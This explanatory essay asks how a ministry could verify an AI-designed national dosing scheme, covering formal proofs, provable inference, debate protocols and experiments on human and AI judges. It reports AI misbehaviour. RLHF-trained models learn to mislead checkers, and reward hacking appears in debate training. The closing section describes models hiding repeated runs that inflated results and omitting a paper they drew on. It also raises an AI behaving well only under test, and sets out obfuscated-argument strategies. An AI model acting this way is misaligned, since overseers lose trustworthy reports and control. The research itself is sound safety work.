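Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no checking program for an idealised computer with unlimited memory could take any supplier's software and always answer correctly whether it was safe. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has it.

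Let φₑ be the function that program e computes, which may give no output for some inputs, and let P be a set of such functions. If P contains some but not all such functions, no algorithm can decide for every e whether φₑ is in P. The functions that never prescribe more than 1,200 milligrams form such a set. A checker that could decide whether any given program computes one of them could also be used to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible.

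Rice's theorem limits methods that must work for every program, so it doesn't prevent a proof about one program designed to be easy to verify. Suppose the last step of a dosing program replaces any dose above 1,200 milligrams with 1,200, and the program has no other way to issue a dose. It can never prescribe more than that, however complicated the earlier steps are, and the proof takes one line. A checker can also avoid the theorem's limit by returning "not proved" when it cannot decide. It would then reject some safe programs, but a ministry could accept those rejections if suppliers had to provide a proof along with their code.

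Proving a guarantee about an AI model of fixed size is difficult mostly because of the computation required. A patient record with 100 yes-or-no entries has a finite number of possible versions, so in principle a computer could test the model on all of them, but at a billion records a second this would take about 40 trillion years. A proof has to use some structure in the model that makes such a search unnecessary, and large neural networks were not designed to have that structure.

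### Where verified software has failed

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three formally verified systems that keep many computers working together. They found 16, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct, although the researchers had searched specifically for such bugs. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified parts to the rest of the computer, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

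Three research systems are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that proofs can be reliable for the parts they cover, and that "verified" should not be read as a description of a whole product. The mistranslated codes in SystmOne were the same kind of fault as most of those bugs, and a flawless proof about the heart-risk formula would not have revealed it. Hardware can also undermine a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues mention verified systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the machines.

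### Cheaper proofs and the specification

Verification used to be too laborious for most software, but AI is quickly changing that. Several AI systems now write proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Anthropic used its model Claude to produce a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose original proof filled 129 pages and took months to verify.

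That theorem was already known, but AI also proves new ones. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points, called zeros, where a particular function equals zero. Anthropic reported that Claude had produced a formally verifiable proof that at least 67.2% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, up from the previously proved minimum of 41.6%.

In mathematics, the statement to prove is usually short and experts agree on what it means, but a dosing scheme has no such agreed statement. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully. An AI could prove that the drug level in every patient's blood stays between 5 and 20, but the ministry would still not know whether that range was right for pregnant women.

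So the difficulty largely moves to the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI here too, to find cases on which two candidate specifications disagree. For example, it might describe a patient who becomes dizzy on a permitted dose and breaks a hip. The ministry would still have to decide whether that counts as a serious harm. A Lean checker can confirm that a proof follows from a definition of harm, but not that patients would accept the definition.

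Proofs that take little effort to produce are still useful to the ministry, because they make it practical to prove many modest claims. There is little dispute about how to specify such claims correctly. One example is that the program never confuses milligrams with micrograms.

### Proving which model produced an answer

Even a sound safety assessment is of little use if the company later runs a different model. A patient or ministry that receives a dose calculation over the internet normally can't tell which model produced it. Provable inference uses cryptography to let them check. The company first publishes a commitment, which is a short string calculated from the model's weights. No one can feasibly find different weights that produce the same string. With each answer, the company's server provides a proof that the committed weights generated that answer from that prompt. The user can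 check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

In the systems described here, the server expresses the calculation as equations between polynomials, and the checker tests these equations at unpredictable points. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at only a few points, so a server that altered the calculation would almost certainly fail the test. The points come from a hash function, which scrambles data in a way nobody should be able to predict, so the server can't prepare for them.

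Anthropic published a system of this kind, FlashProve, in November 2026. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes it alongside a rival system. FlashProve can prove that an answer came from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters, while keeping the weights secret. The proof for each request is about 18.8 megabytes. Anthropic has machine-checked proofs in Lean that the protocol is sound, but it has only tested the programs that implement the protocol, so they could still contain faults. Most of the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found were in much the same place.

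By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token (a word or piece of a word), the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choices that models often make between likely tokens. Solberg also points out that a truncated answer still passes the check as a shorter answer. If the model wrote "take two tablets a day, or one if you have kidney disease", a server could cut the sentence after "day" and still have a valid proof.

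Solberg's own system, Sable, covers whole answers, including where they stop. Proving an answer takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it, and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens to a model with 32 billion parameters. At that price, proving one such request for each of the 50 million patients would cost about $3.2 million, which a national health system could afford. But Sable's proofs leak information, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

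FlashProve and Sable also have to change the model slightly. Ordinary AI chips round numbers in ways that depend on the order of operations, so the same prompt can give different results. Both systems avoid this by using whole-number versions of the models. On two sets of text, the most likely next token in FlashProve's version differed from the original model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. An evaluator would need to run the safety tests on the whole-number version, because the proof identifies that version.

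These proofs don't show that an answer is safe. Solberg calculates a soundness error for Sable of 2⁻¹⁰³, or roughly one in ten million trillion trillion, if the hash function behaves ideally. A model that prescribed ten times the right dose could come with an equally strong proof. The proofs would instead let the ministry link the model in use to the tested one. If the ministry checked them and held the right commitment, it would detect a supplier swapping in a cheaper model or an untested update. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that developers have their own reason to want this, since it could expose tampering by insiders.

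### HAWK and the value of "no known attack"

The hash functions behind these proofs are considered secure only because nobody has publicly found a practical way to break them. The same is true of most cryptography, and a recent failure shows how quickly such confidence can change.

HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which show that a message is authentic. It was designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that the Claude Mythos Preview model had then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not a specialist in this branch of cryptography.

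The attack roughly halved HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, it cut the estimated work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a 67-million-fold reduction. Larger versions remained impractical to break, and no one had yet put HAWK into use. But restoring the intended security would have meant doubling the key size, which removed much of the scheme's appeal. Leiden University, where one of the designers works, said the episode showed both AI's promise and how hard it is to make security future-proof.

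Mathematicians had already shown that anyone who could efficiently find a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's underlying structure could use it in an attack. They had not shown whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently, and Mythos found one. No proof turned out to be false, but the argument for HAWK's security, like the dosing theorem, depended on an unproved condition.

Two years without a successful attack was some evidence of security. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a program that has not yet failed, that record would give even odds of another two years without one. But the rule assumes that conditions stay the same, and the attackers improved in this case. A longer record under heavier scrutiny is stronger evidence. Mythos also analyzed AES, the encryption standard that NIST adopted in 2001. It sped up the best attack on a weakened version by a factor of 200 to 800, but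 that attack is still far from practical and does not break the full cipher.

A developer that reports that its experts could not make a model behave dangerously offers the same kind of assurance as HAWK's reviewers did. To judge that assurance, the ministry would want to know who had tried, for how long and with what tools. It would also want new attempts whenever better tools appeared.

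## Judging a plan that only its author fully understands

If the ministry can neither test the dosing scheme on enough patients nor prove it safe, its experts can still study it and judge whether it looks sound. They are less capable than the AI that wrote it, but that may not matter if checking a plan is easier than producing one. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about how often checking is easier.

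### Checking and producing

Computer science makes this idea exact with NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Suppose a hospital stocks 100 medicines, knows which pairs interact badly, and asks whether it could choose 20 with no bad pair among them. Trying every set of 20, at a billion a second, would take about 17,000 years, but anyone given a list of 20 can check it by looking up 190 pairs. Faster search methods exist, but most computer scientists believe some problems in NP are far harder to solve than to check.

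Only a "yes" answer is sure to have such a proof. If no safe set of 20 exists, there may be no short way to show it. Safety claims tend to resemble the "no" answer. One patient record with a lethal dose refutes the claim that the scheme never prescribes one, but no single record confirms it.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, offers a counterexample in which producing something is easier than checking it. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. The comparison is slightly unfair, because only the writer gets to choose the program. Paul Christiano, who helped invent AI debate, replies that a customer who wants a halting program can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Wentworth answers that checking gets hard when the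 checker has to cover every possible input, especially if somebody is looking for inputs that will fool it.

### Is evaluation usually easier?

Christiano thinks checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Researchers can recognise a good paper that they could not have written, and engineers can test a new chip without knowing how to design one. Leike (2023) gives more everyday examples in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, such as spectators seeing who is winning a match and shoppers knowing which smartphone they prefer.

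Most of these examples concern qualities that show up in ordinary use. A shopper soon learns whether a phone is fast, but not whether its battery has a one-in-a-million chance of catching fire. The dosing promise concerns a risk of that size. Leike grants some exceptions, such as codes that are easier to write than to break, and is unsure whether anyone has a good way to judge economic policy, which a dosing scheme for 50 million people resembles in some ways.

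Wentworth objects that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one carried a death sentence, he argues, hardly anybody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that under that penalty nobody would dare to write papers either, and that a reasonable chance of catching bad work is enough to delegate work to AI. That seems right for work that comes in many small pieces, where the supervisor can correct the AI after catching one bad piece, but it is less reassuring when the whole country is about to adopt a single scheme.

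Christiano's better argument is that a fault may be hard to find but easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out. He cites a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and says that in the entries he has examined, laypeople can recognise the problem fairly quickly once it is explained. A second AI could therefore search for faults while people judge only what it finds. Wentworth doubts that the lack of known exceptions to this pattern means much, because people would usually miss faults that are hard to confirm. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem for 11 years.

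A critic can prove that software is insecure by breaking into it. Similarly, a critic of the dosing plan can prove a unit error by showing the absurd dose it produces. But if the critic says that a normal-looking dose will damage the kidneys of one patient in 100,000, there is no quick way to prove it.

Wentworth also argues that in many fields most of the expertise lies in knowing what to ask. Cryptography gives this some support, since learning which attacks a cipher must resist probably took far more work than designing any one cipher. The ministry's pharmacists might check every dose against the textbooks and never ask what happens in a heatwave, when millions of dehydrated patients clear the drug more slowly at the same time. A critic that raised the heatwave would solve the problem, because the pharmacists would see at once that the question mattered, but the ministry would then be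 relying on the critic to think of it.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a different objection, which is that a reader can't follow an ambitious plan from start to finish like a story, because the plan branches. It might call for running some experiments, thinking about the results and then doing whatever seems best, so most of its steps don't exist yet when the reader approves it. Soares concludes that the reader has to trust the author's judgement.

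Unlike a printed table of doses, a scheme that gives each patient a monthly blood test and then picks one of five adjustments is a tree. One patient's year could take 244 million different courses. Nobody could read them all, but the ministry could insist on a rule for every branch, such as never raising a dose by more than a tenth in one month. Twelve such rises would still triple the dose, so the dose would need a cap as well. Soares was thinking of plans to invent new technology, which leave much more to the author's later judgement than this scheme does.

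The ministry could answer all of these objections by rejecting every plan it cannot check. Supporters accept that this would reject many good plans, because an AI can easily write more. But each new plan is also another chance for the experts to approve a bad one. Suppose one plan in 100 is good, and the experts approve half of the good plans and 1% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 plans, they would approve 50 good ones and 99 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the approved plans would be bad.

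Rejecting the plan can also harm patients. If doctors' own dosing causes 500 serious harms a year and the AI's plan would cause 50, each year of refusal leads to 450 more serious harms. Rejection works well when the AI can rewrite its plan in a form that people can check without losing much of the benefit, but there is no general reason to expect that it can.

### Interactive proofs

A weak checker can sometimes test an expert's claim by questioning the expert, rather than just reading the claim and rejecting it. Suppose an expert says that two white powders are different, but a judge cannot tell them apart. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose one, hands it to the expert and asks which it is, then repeats this 20 times. If the powders were identical, the expert could only guess, and would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the judge can be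 confident that the powders differ, even though the judge still cannot tell which is which.

This is an interactive proof, which *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes as a protocol in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier should accept a true statement and, with high probability, reject a false one. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time.

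These classical proofs need a mathematically defined computation, but the dosing plan also depends on human judgements, such as whether a doctor would call a reaction serious. Theorists represent such judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. No interactive proof works for every computation that consults an oracle, because the conclusion may depend on every answer being right, and then the verifier has to check them all.

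Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it would still hold if a small share of the answers were wrong. The verifier can then spot-check the answers. If a false conclusion requires at least 5% of the answers to be wrong, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding an error.

For the dosing promise, the answers might be 50 million statements, one per patient, that the patient will not suffer a serious harm this year. The promise fails if just 51 of them are false, about one in a million, so the verifier would have to check nearly three million patients. This is the rule of three again, so the interactive proof has not reduced the number of patients to check.

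### Debate between two AI systems

Debate adds a second AI to look for the false statement. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two systems take turns making short statements, after which a person decides which one gave the more truthful and useful information. One might defend the dosing plan while the other says that it overdoses patients with weak kidneys. They would argue over a formula, then over one term in it, and finally over whether the term takes a patient's weight in kilograms or pounds, which an official can look up.

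Such a debate can cover a large argument while examining only a small part of it. If each claim rests on ten smaller ones and the argument is six levels deep, it ends in a million small claims, but the debate follows only one path down to one of them. In theory a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, and unlike the results for classical interactive proofs, this one still holds when the argument relies on human judgement.

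That theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues add that the two must be equally capable and that one of them must be truthful, which depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that with realistic limits on computing, an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long to write out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that the field also assumes something more basic, that the right answer can be certified at all.

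### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that in tests of debate with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

One simple example uses a number that is the product of two huge secret primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into ten ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which, since that would mean finding a factor. The dishonest debater then divides whichever range the opponent challenges again, and the judge almost always ends up checking a range that has no factor.

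Barnes and Christiano think that judges could learn to reject this trick. The arguments in their physics debates were harder to deal with, because honest arguments were also long and could fail at any of many steps. Two honest arguments had each reached about 30 steps with less than half written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a final step to side with the honest debater on it.

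A debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. It picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, then repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, it ends up with many plausible but false claims. Training that rewards an AI only for winning could therefore produce these arguments without anyone intending it.

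Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough, or robust enough, that a random search would expose it if it were false. Many sound beliefs don't come with such an argument. An experienced doctor may be rightly confident about a dose because of thousands of earlier patients, but unable to justify it step by step to a layperson. An AI that learned dosing from millions of records could be in the same position.

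### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) presents a protocol designed to get around this problem, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to state how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down further.

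In each round, the protocol checks whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous one. In the last round, a human judge answers the small question that remains. If the prover correctly said which way the estimator was wrong, it gains points in proportion to the size of the error, and the estimator loses the same number.

Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of them false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator's 90% is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error falls to about one point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw, and the estimator doesn't need to find it.

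A dishonest estimator could also exploit small errors. It could make a correct argument look doubtful by slightly lowering its estimate for every claim. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller answer has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of changing. If two-thirds of studies report that a drug works, the claim that most studies report this has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, an error in any one of those 50 would overturn the claim, so ρ is 50.

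If a stable argument is available and training works as the theory requires, the prover will answer all but a small fraction of questions correctly. If the only available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety.

The other assumptions are demanding. The prover must know the answer to every smaller claim in its argument, and the human judge must answer the last question correctly. Irving considers systematic human bias a big issue, partly because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the answer about this particular medicine could still be wrong.

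The theory also doesn't provide a practical way to build the estimator. The proof constructs one using a procedure that requires the right answers in advance, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds something as good. The computation required rises steeply with the number of claims per round. With ten claims, one factor in the formula is about a billion.

The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

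The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, have since designed a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the opponent can either win the debate by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or challenge a claim chosen at random. If the prover falsely says that two-thirds of studies are favourable when most are not, at least a quarter of the supposedly favourable ones must be misdescribed, and 11 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The guarantee covers each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while treating human judgement as a black box.

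Their result is discouraging if the AI argues for the dosing promise patient by patient. It would take 51 false statements among 50 million to overturn the promise, so ρ is about 980,000 and each random challenge would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. The AI could instead offer a general argument of perhaps ten claims about how the body handles the drug, which would be far less sensitive. But an official would still have to judge the small claims at the end, and nobody can tell by looking at a dose whether it harms one patient in a million.

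Debate can also reveal only what the debaters know. If neither AI has thought of heatwaves, an honest prover can win with a plan that fails in one. Debate has shown some benefit in trials with real judges, but those results don't remove this limit.

### Trusting the author

A ministry that cannot judge the plan might try to judge its author instead. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and track records. Most of this evidence is less useful to the ministry because it has only one expert.

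Goldman accepts that novices usually cannot assess an expert's technical claims, but they may still notice when one expert answers every objection and another does not. Without a rival expert, the ministry cannot make that comparison, though it could ask another AI to raise objections. Goldman calls quick, smooth replies problematic evidence because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Language models are also very good at producing such replies, so the ministry should not be too impressed by them.

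Agreement helps only if the second expert is less likely to agree when the first is wrong. Suppose another AI endorses 90% of the author's safe plans and 30% of its unsafe ones. Its endorsement triples the odds that a plan is safe. If it endorses 90% of both, its endorsement is no evidence of safety, and neither are a thousand more from copies of it. Goldman makes the same point with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. Separate models that learned from much the same data could add almost as little evidence, and the ministry would have trouble finding out whether they did.

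Credentials depend on other experts who could judge the candidate, so they are useful only for tasks on which someone could mark the AI's answers. The ministry can still find some evidence of bias. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 5% of those funded by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those funded by non-profits. The ministry can easily see that the developer wants to sell its system, but it is much harder to see what the AI itself has learned to aim for, and there is no disinterested rival to consult.

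Of the ways to judge an expert, checking their track record still works best when nobody else fully understands the plan. Goldman gives the example of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, which only specialists can predict now but anyone there will be able to check on the day. Similarly, the AI could predict thousands of patients' blood levels a week ahead, and nurses could measure them. A long run of accurate predictions would be good evidence that the AI understands blood levels. It would be much weaker evidence about harms that occur once in a million patient-years, or about unusual conditions that the record does not include. Soares adds that a sufficiently capable AI could tell a trial from real use and behave well only in the trial.

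*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to this line of work, doubts that novices who try to choose between conflicting experts will reliably reach better justified judgements. Dismissing track records altogether seems too strong for the ministry, since officials can compare predictions with measurements without settling any technical dispute. The doubt applies more strongly to the other items on Goldman's list.

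### What the ministry can check, try or undo

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that people normally do both. For example, they may trust a colleague's report partly because they know the colleague was trying to get it right. It is harder to get that kind of evidence about an AI.

Carlsmith, writing about using AI to automate AI safety research, sorts research by how easily people can evaluate it. The easiest kind improves a metric that everyone agrees on. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, but experiments and mathematics have given it a good record. Conceptual work, such as philosophy and forecasting, is the hardest, because people can only think and argue about it, and they often still disagree.

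The dosing plan raises questions of each kind. The share of patients whose blood levels stay within range is a number. Ordinary science can investigate why some patients clear the drug slowly. Whether the plan could harm millions of people at once in a way no one has noticed is closer to a conceptual question, and the guarantee depends heavily on the answer.

| Part of the plan | What the ministry can do | What it must still take on trust |
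|---|---|---|
| Every dose follows the stated rule and stays below the cap | Check all the doses by computer | That the rule and the cap are right |
| Blood levels stay within range | Measure them in a few thousand patients | That other patients will respond alike |
| Common harms are rare enough | Introduce the scheme in stages and stop if they appear | That no harm takes longer to appear than a stage lasts |
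| Unusual patients get special doses | Use a simpler rule or leave them to their doctors | The AI's estimate of what they lose |
| At most one serious harm per million a year, with no shared fault | Watch for harms after the national launch | Nearly all of it at launch |

Starting with a few patients is better at limiting the damage from a bad scheme than at confirming that a scheme is safe. Suppose the scheme harms one patient in 1,000 each year, and doctors can recognise these harms. A national launch would harm 50,000 people in the first year. A year-long first stage with 3,000 patients would harm about three, and would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one harm. Later stages could be larger, but even 300,000 patients followed for a year without a single harm would only rule out an annual risk above one in 100,000. A scheme with that risk would cause 500 harms a year nationally,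 ten times as many as the AI promised.

A staged rollout limits harm only if the harm appears quickly. If the ministry added 500,000 patients a week and damage took eight weeks to show, four million people would have started before anyone detected it. A stage that ran from October to March would also miss any harm that appears only in a heatwave. The ministry could return everyone to their old doses if doctors still remembered how to set them, but this would not reverse kidney damage that had already occurred.

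A ministry that chooses a simpler plan may give up less than it seems to. Suppose the AI's scheme uses 300 facts about each patient, and the AI estimates that it would cause 50 serious harms a year, while a printed table based on age, weight and kidney function would cause 80. The ministry could never confirm a difference of 30 among all the serious harms that these patients suffer from other causes. By choosing the table, it would give up a benefit it knows about only from the AI and get a plan its own pharmacists could check line by line.

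The choice would be harder if the complex scheme were predicted to prevent 5,000 harms a year. But the ministry could test for a difference that large in a very large trial.

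## Experiments on whether checkers catch false claims and hidden faults

An AI critic or an outside auditor might help the ministry's officials notice a mistake in the dosing plan that they would have missed alone. Researchers have measured how much such help improves people's ability to find errors, usually by asking questions whose answers the researchers already know or by planting a fault for people to find. Most of these experiments are small, and the errors in them are far more common than a harm that affects one person in a million.

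### People and weaker AI models as judges

The most encouraging early trials of debate hid information from the judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked questions about stories that only the AI debaters could read. The debaters quoted from the stories while arguing for different answers. People chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Some of this gain must have come from seeing the quotations. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also ran debates in 2024 in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw, but debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The ministry's position is more like that of the judge in these later debates, since it can read the whole plan and lacks only the ability to judge it.

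Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In the standard version, experimenters assign it the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reviews earlier trials, reports that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made them less accurate. A ministry that hears only from the AI that wrote the plan is in a similar position to these judges, although nobody would have told that AI to defend a bad one.

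In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Another group heard from a single consultant. The researchers also gave the debates to weaker AI judges.

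| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, after a consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, voting after a debate, with surer votes counting for more | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, after a debate | 72% | 48% |

Debate improved people's answers, while consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate. But the debate group happened to start ten points behind the consultancy group, and below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. After the sessions it was only nine points ahead. The percentages imply that each group had roughly 80 to 90 people, so a nine-point gap could easily be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), a later trial, also found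 that debate helped people, though by less.

Even after a debate, individual judges were wrong about two times in five. Ignoring officials who felt unsure would not help the ministry enough, because among people who had read a debate, judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75% of the time, and only 28% of judgements were that confident. Voting helped more than discussion did. When people discussed the question after the debate, the share of right answers went from 63% to 62%.

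The results for AI judges matter because people could never read a debate about every decision that AI systems make. After the debate, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, Gemma did much worse, and the apparent decline for Claude Sonnet 4 may be chance. Carro and colleagues think that debate may help most when the debaters are clearly more capable than the judge but not so far ahead that the judge can't follow them. They did not vary that gap directly, so this is a guess.

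Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. To make the judges disagree, the researchers instructed some to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, an outvoted judge with the true belief gave up the right answer 26% of the time, while one with the false belief switched to the right answer 18% of the time. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, with rates of 19% and 26% respectively. This fits the earlier point that agreement between copies is poor evidence. However, the judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so it isn't clear that the variety of models caused the difference.

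*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic is useful. One AI solved a problem, a second said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the judge's verdicts were clearly better with the critic than with the solver alone. The judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

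The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge then checked the critique. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had received a critique. It tended to summarise the objection instead of testing it. Rebuttals did not help, so one independent critique worked as well as a longer debate and used less computation.

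Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but their condition suggests a simple precaution. Before relying on an AI critic, the ministry could test the critic and its own pharmacists on the same few hundred old prescriptions with known errors. If the critic found no more errors than the pharmacists, it would probably add little. If it found more, the ministry could see whether the pharmacists checked the critic's objections or merely repeated them.

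Programming is a favourable case for critics because they can name an input on which the program fails, and the judge can work through it. Judges would find it much harder to confirm rare harms from the dosing plan. These trials also don't show how judges would cope with a plan thousands of pages long, since the debates between Opus models ran to at most 600 words.

### Answers that train people to approve

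Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, can also make checkers less accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this by training models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then giving people a few minutes to judge each result. The training made people more likely to approve the answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

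The models learned to produce whatever raised their score, including wrong answers that looked right, though nobody had told them to mislead anyone. The time limit probably made these answers harder to catch, since someone with a whole day could have run the programs on many more inputs. But a ministry reviewing doses for 50 million patients would also have very little time for each patient.

Wen and colleagues then rewarded models only for correct answers, which is possible when the answers are known. Correctness rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the explanations were often so unconvincing that people marked themselves unsure. This supports the view that the approval-based reward taught the first models to exploit human weaknesses. It also shows a difficulty for the ministry, because a dosing AI trained only on patients' outcomes might choose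 better doses but explain them badly, and the officials could then prefer a worse system with better explanations.

Later work suggests that debate during training may help. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the first evidence that it reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In another 2026 experiment, by Wells and colleagues, training debaters against a weaker AI judge improved their mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

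### AI systems reporting on their own work

An AI that designed the dosing scheme would probably also run the simulations and write the report for the ministry. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested how far such reports can be trusted. Their research group, Epoch AI, asked two models to invent a better method for the later stages of training an AI model. A recent paper by human researchers had described such a method, but the models had never seen it and had no internet access. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips.

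GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all. Both overstated their results. They had repeated almost identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also made old ideas sound new.

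The same trick would defeat the earlier testing rules. Suppose an AI tries 20 versions of the dosing scheme, each with a true risk just above one in a million, and follows each for three million person-years. Each version has about a 5% chance of causing no harms in that time, so the chance that at least one of the 20 causes none is about 64%. A report on only that version would seem to meet the rule of three without containing any false statements. The ministry would need a complete list of the AI's trials, preferably a list the AI could not edit.

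Owen and Bye could not tell whether the models were cheating, confused or inconsistent. They tested only one research problem, and it was unusually easy to check because the human result gave a clear standard. Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper did better but did not match it. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, based its method partly on the paper but did not mention it.

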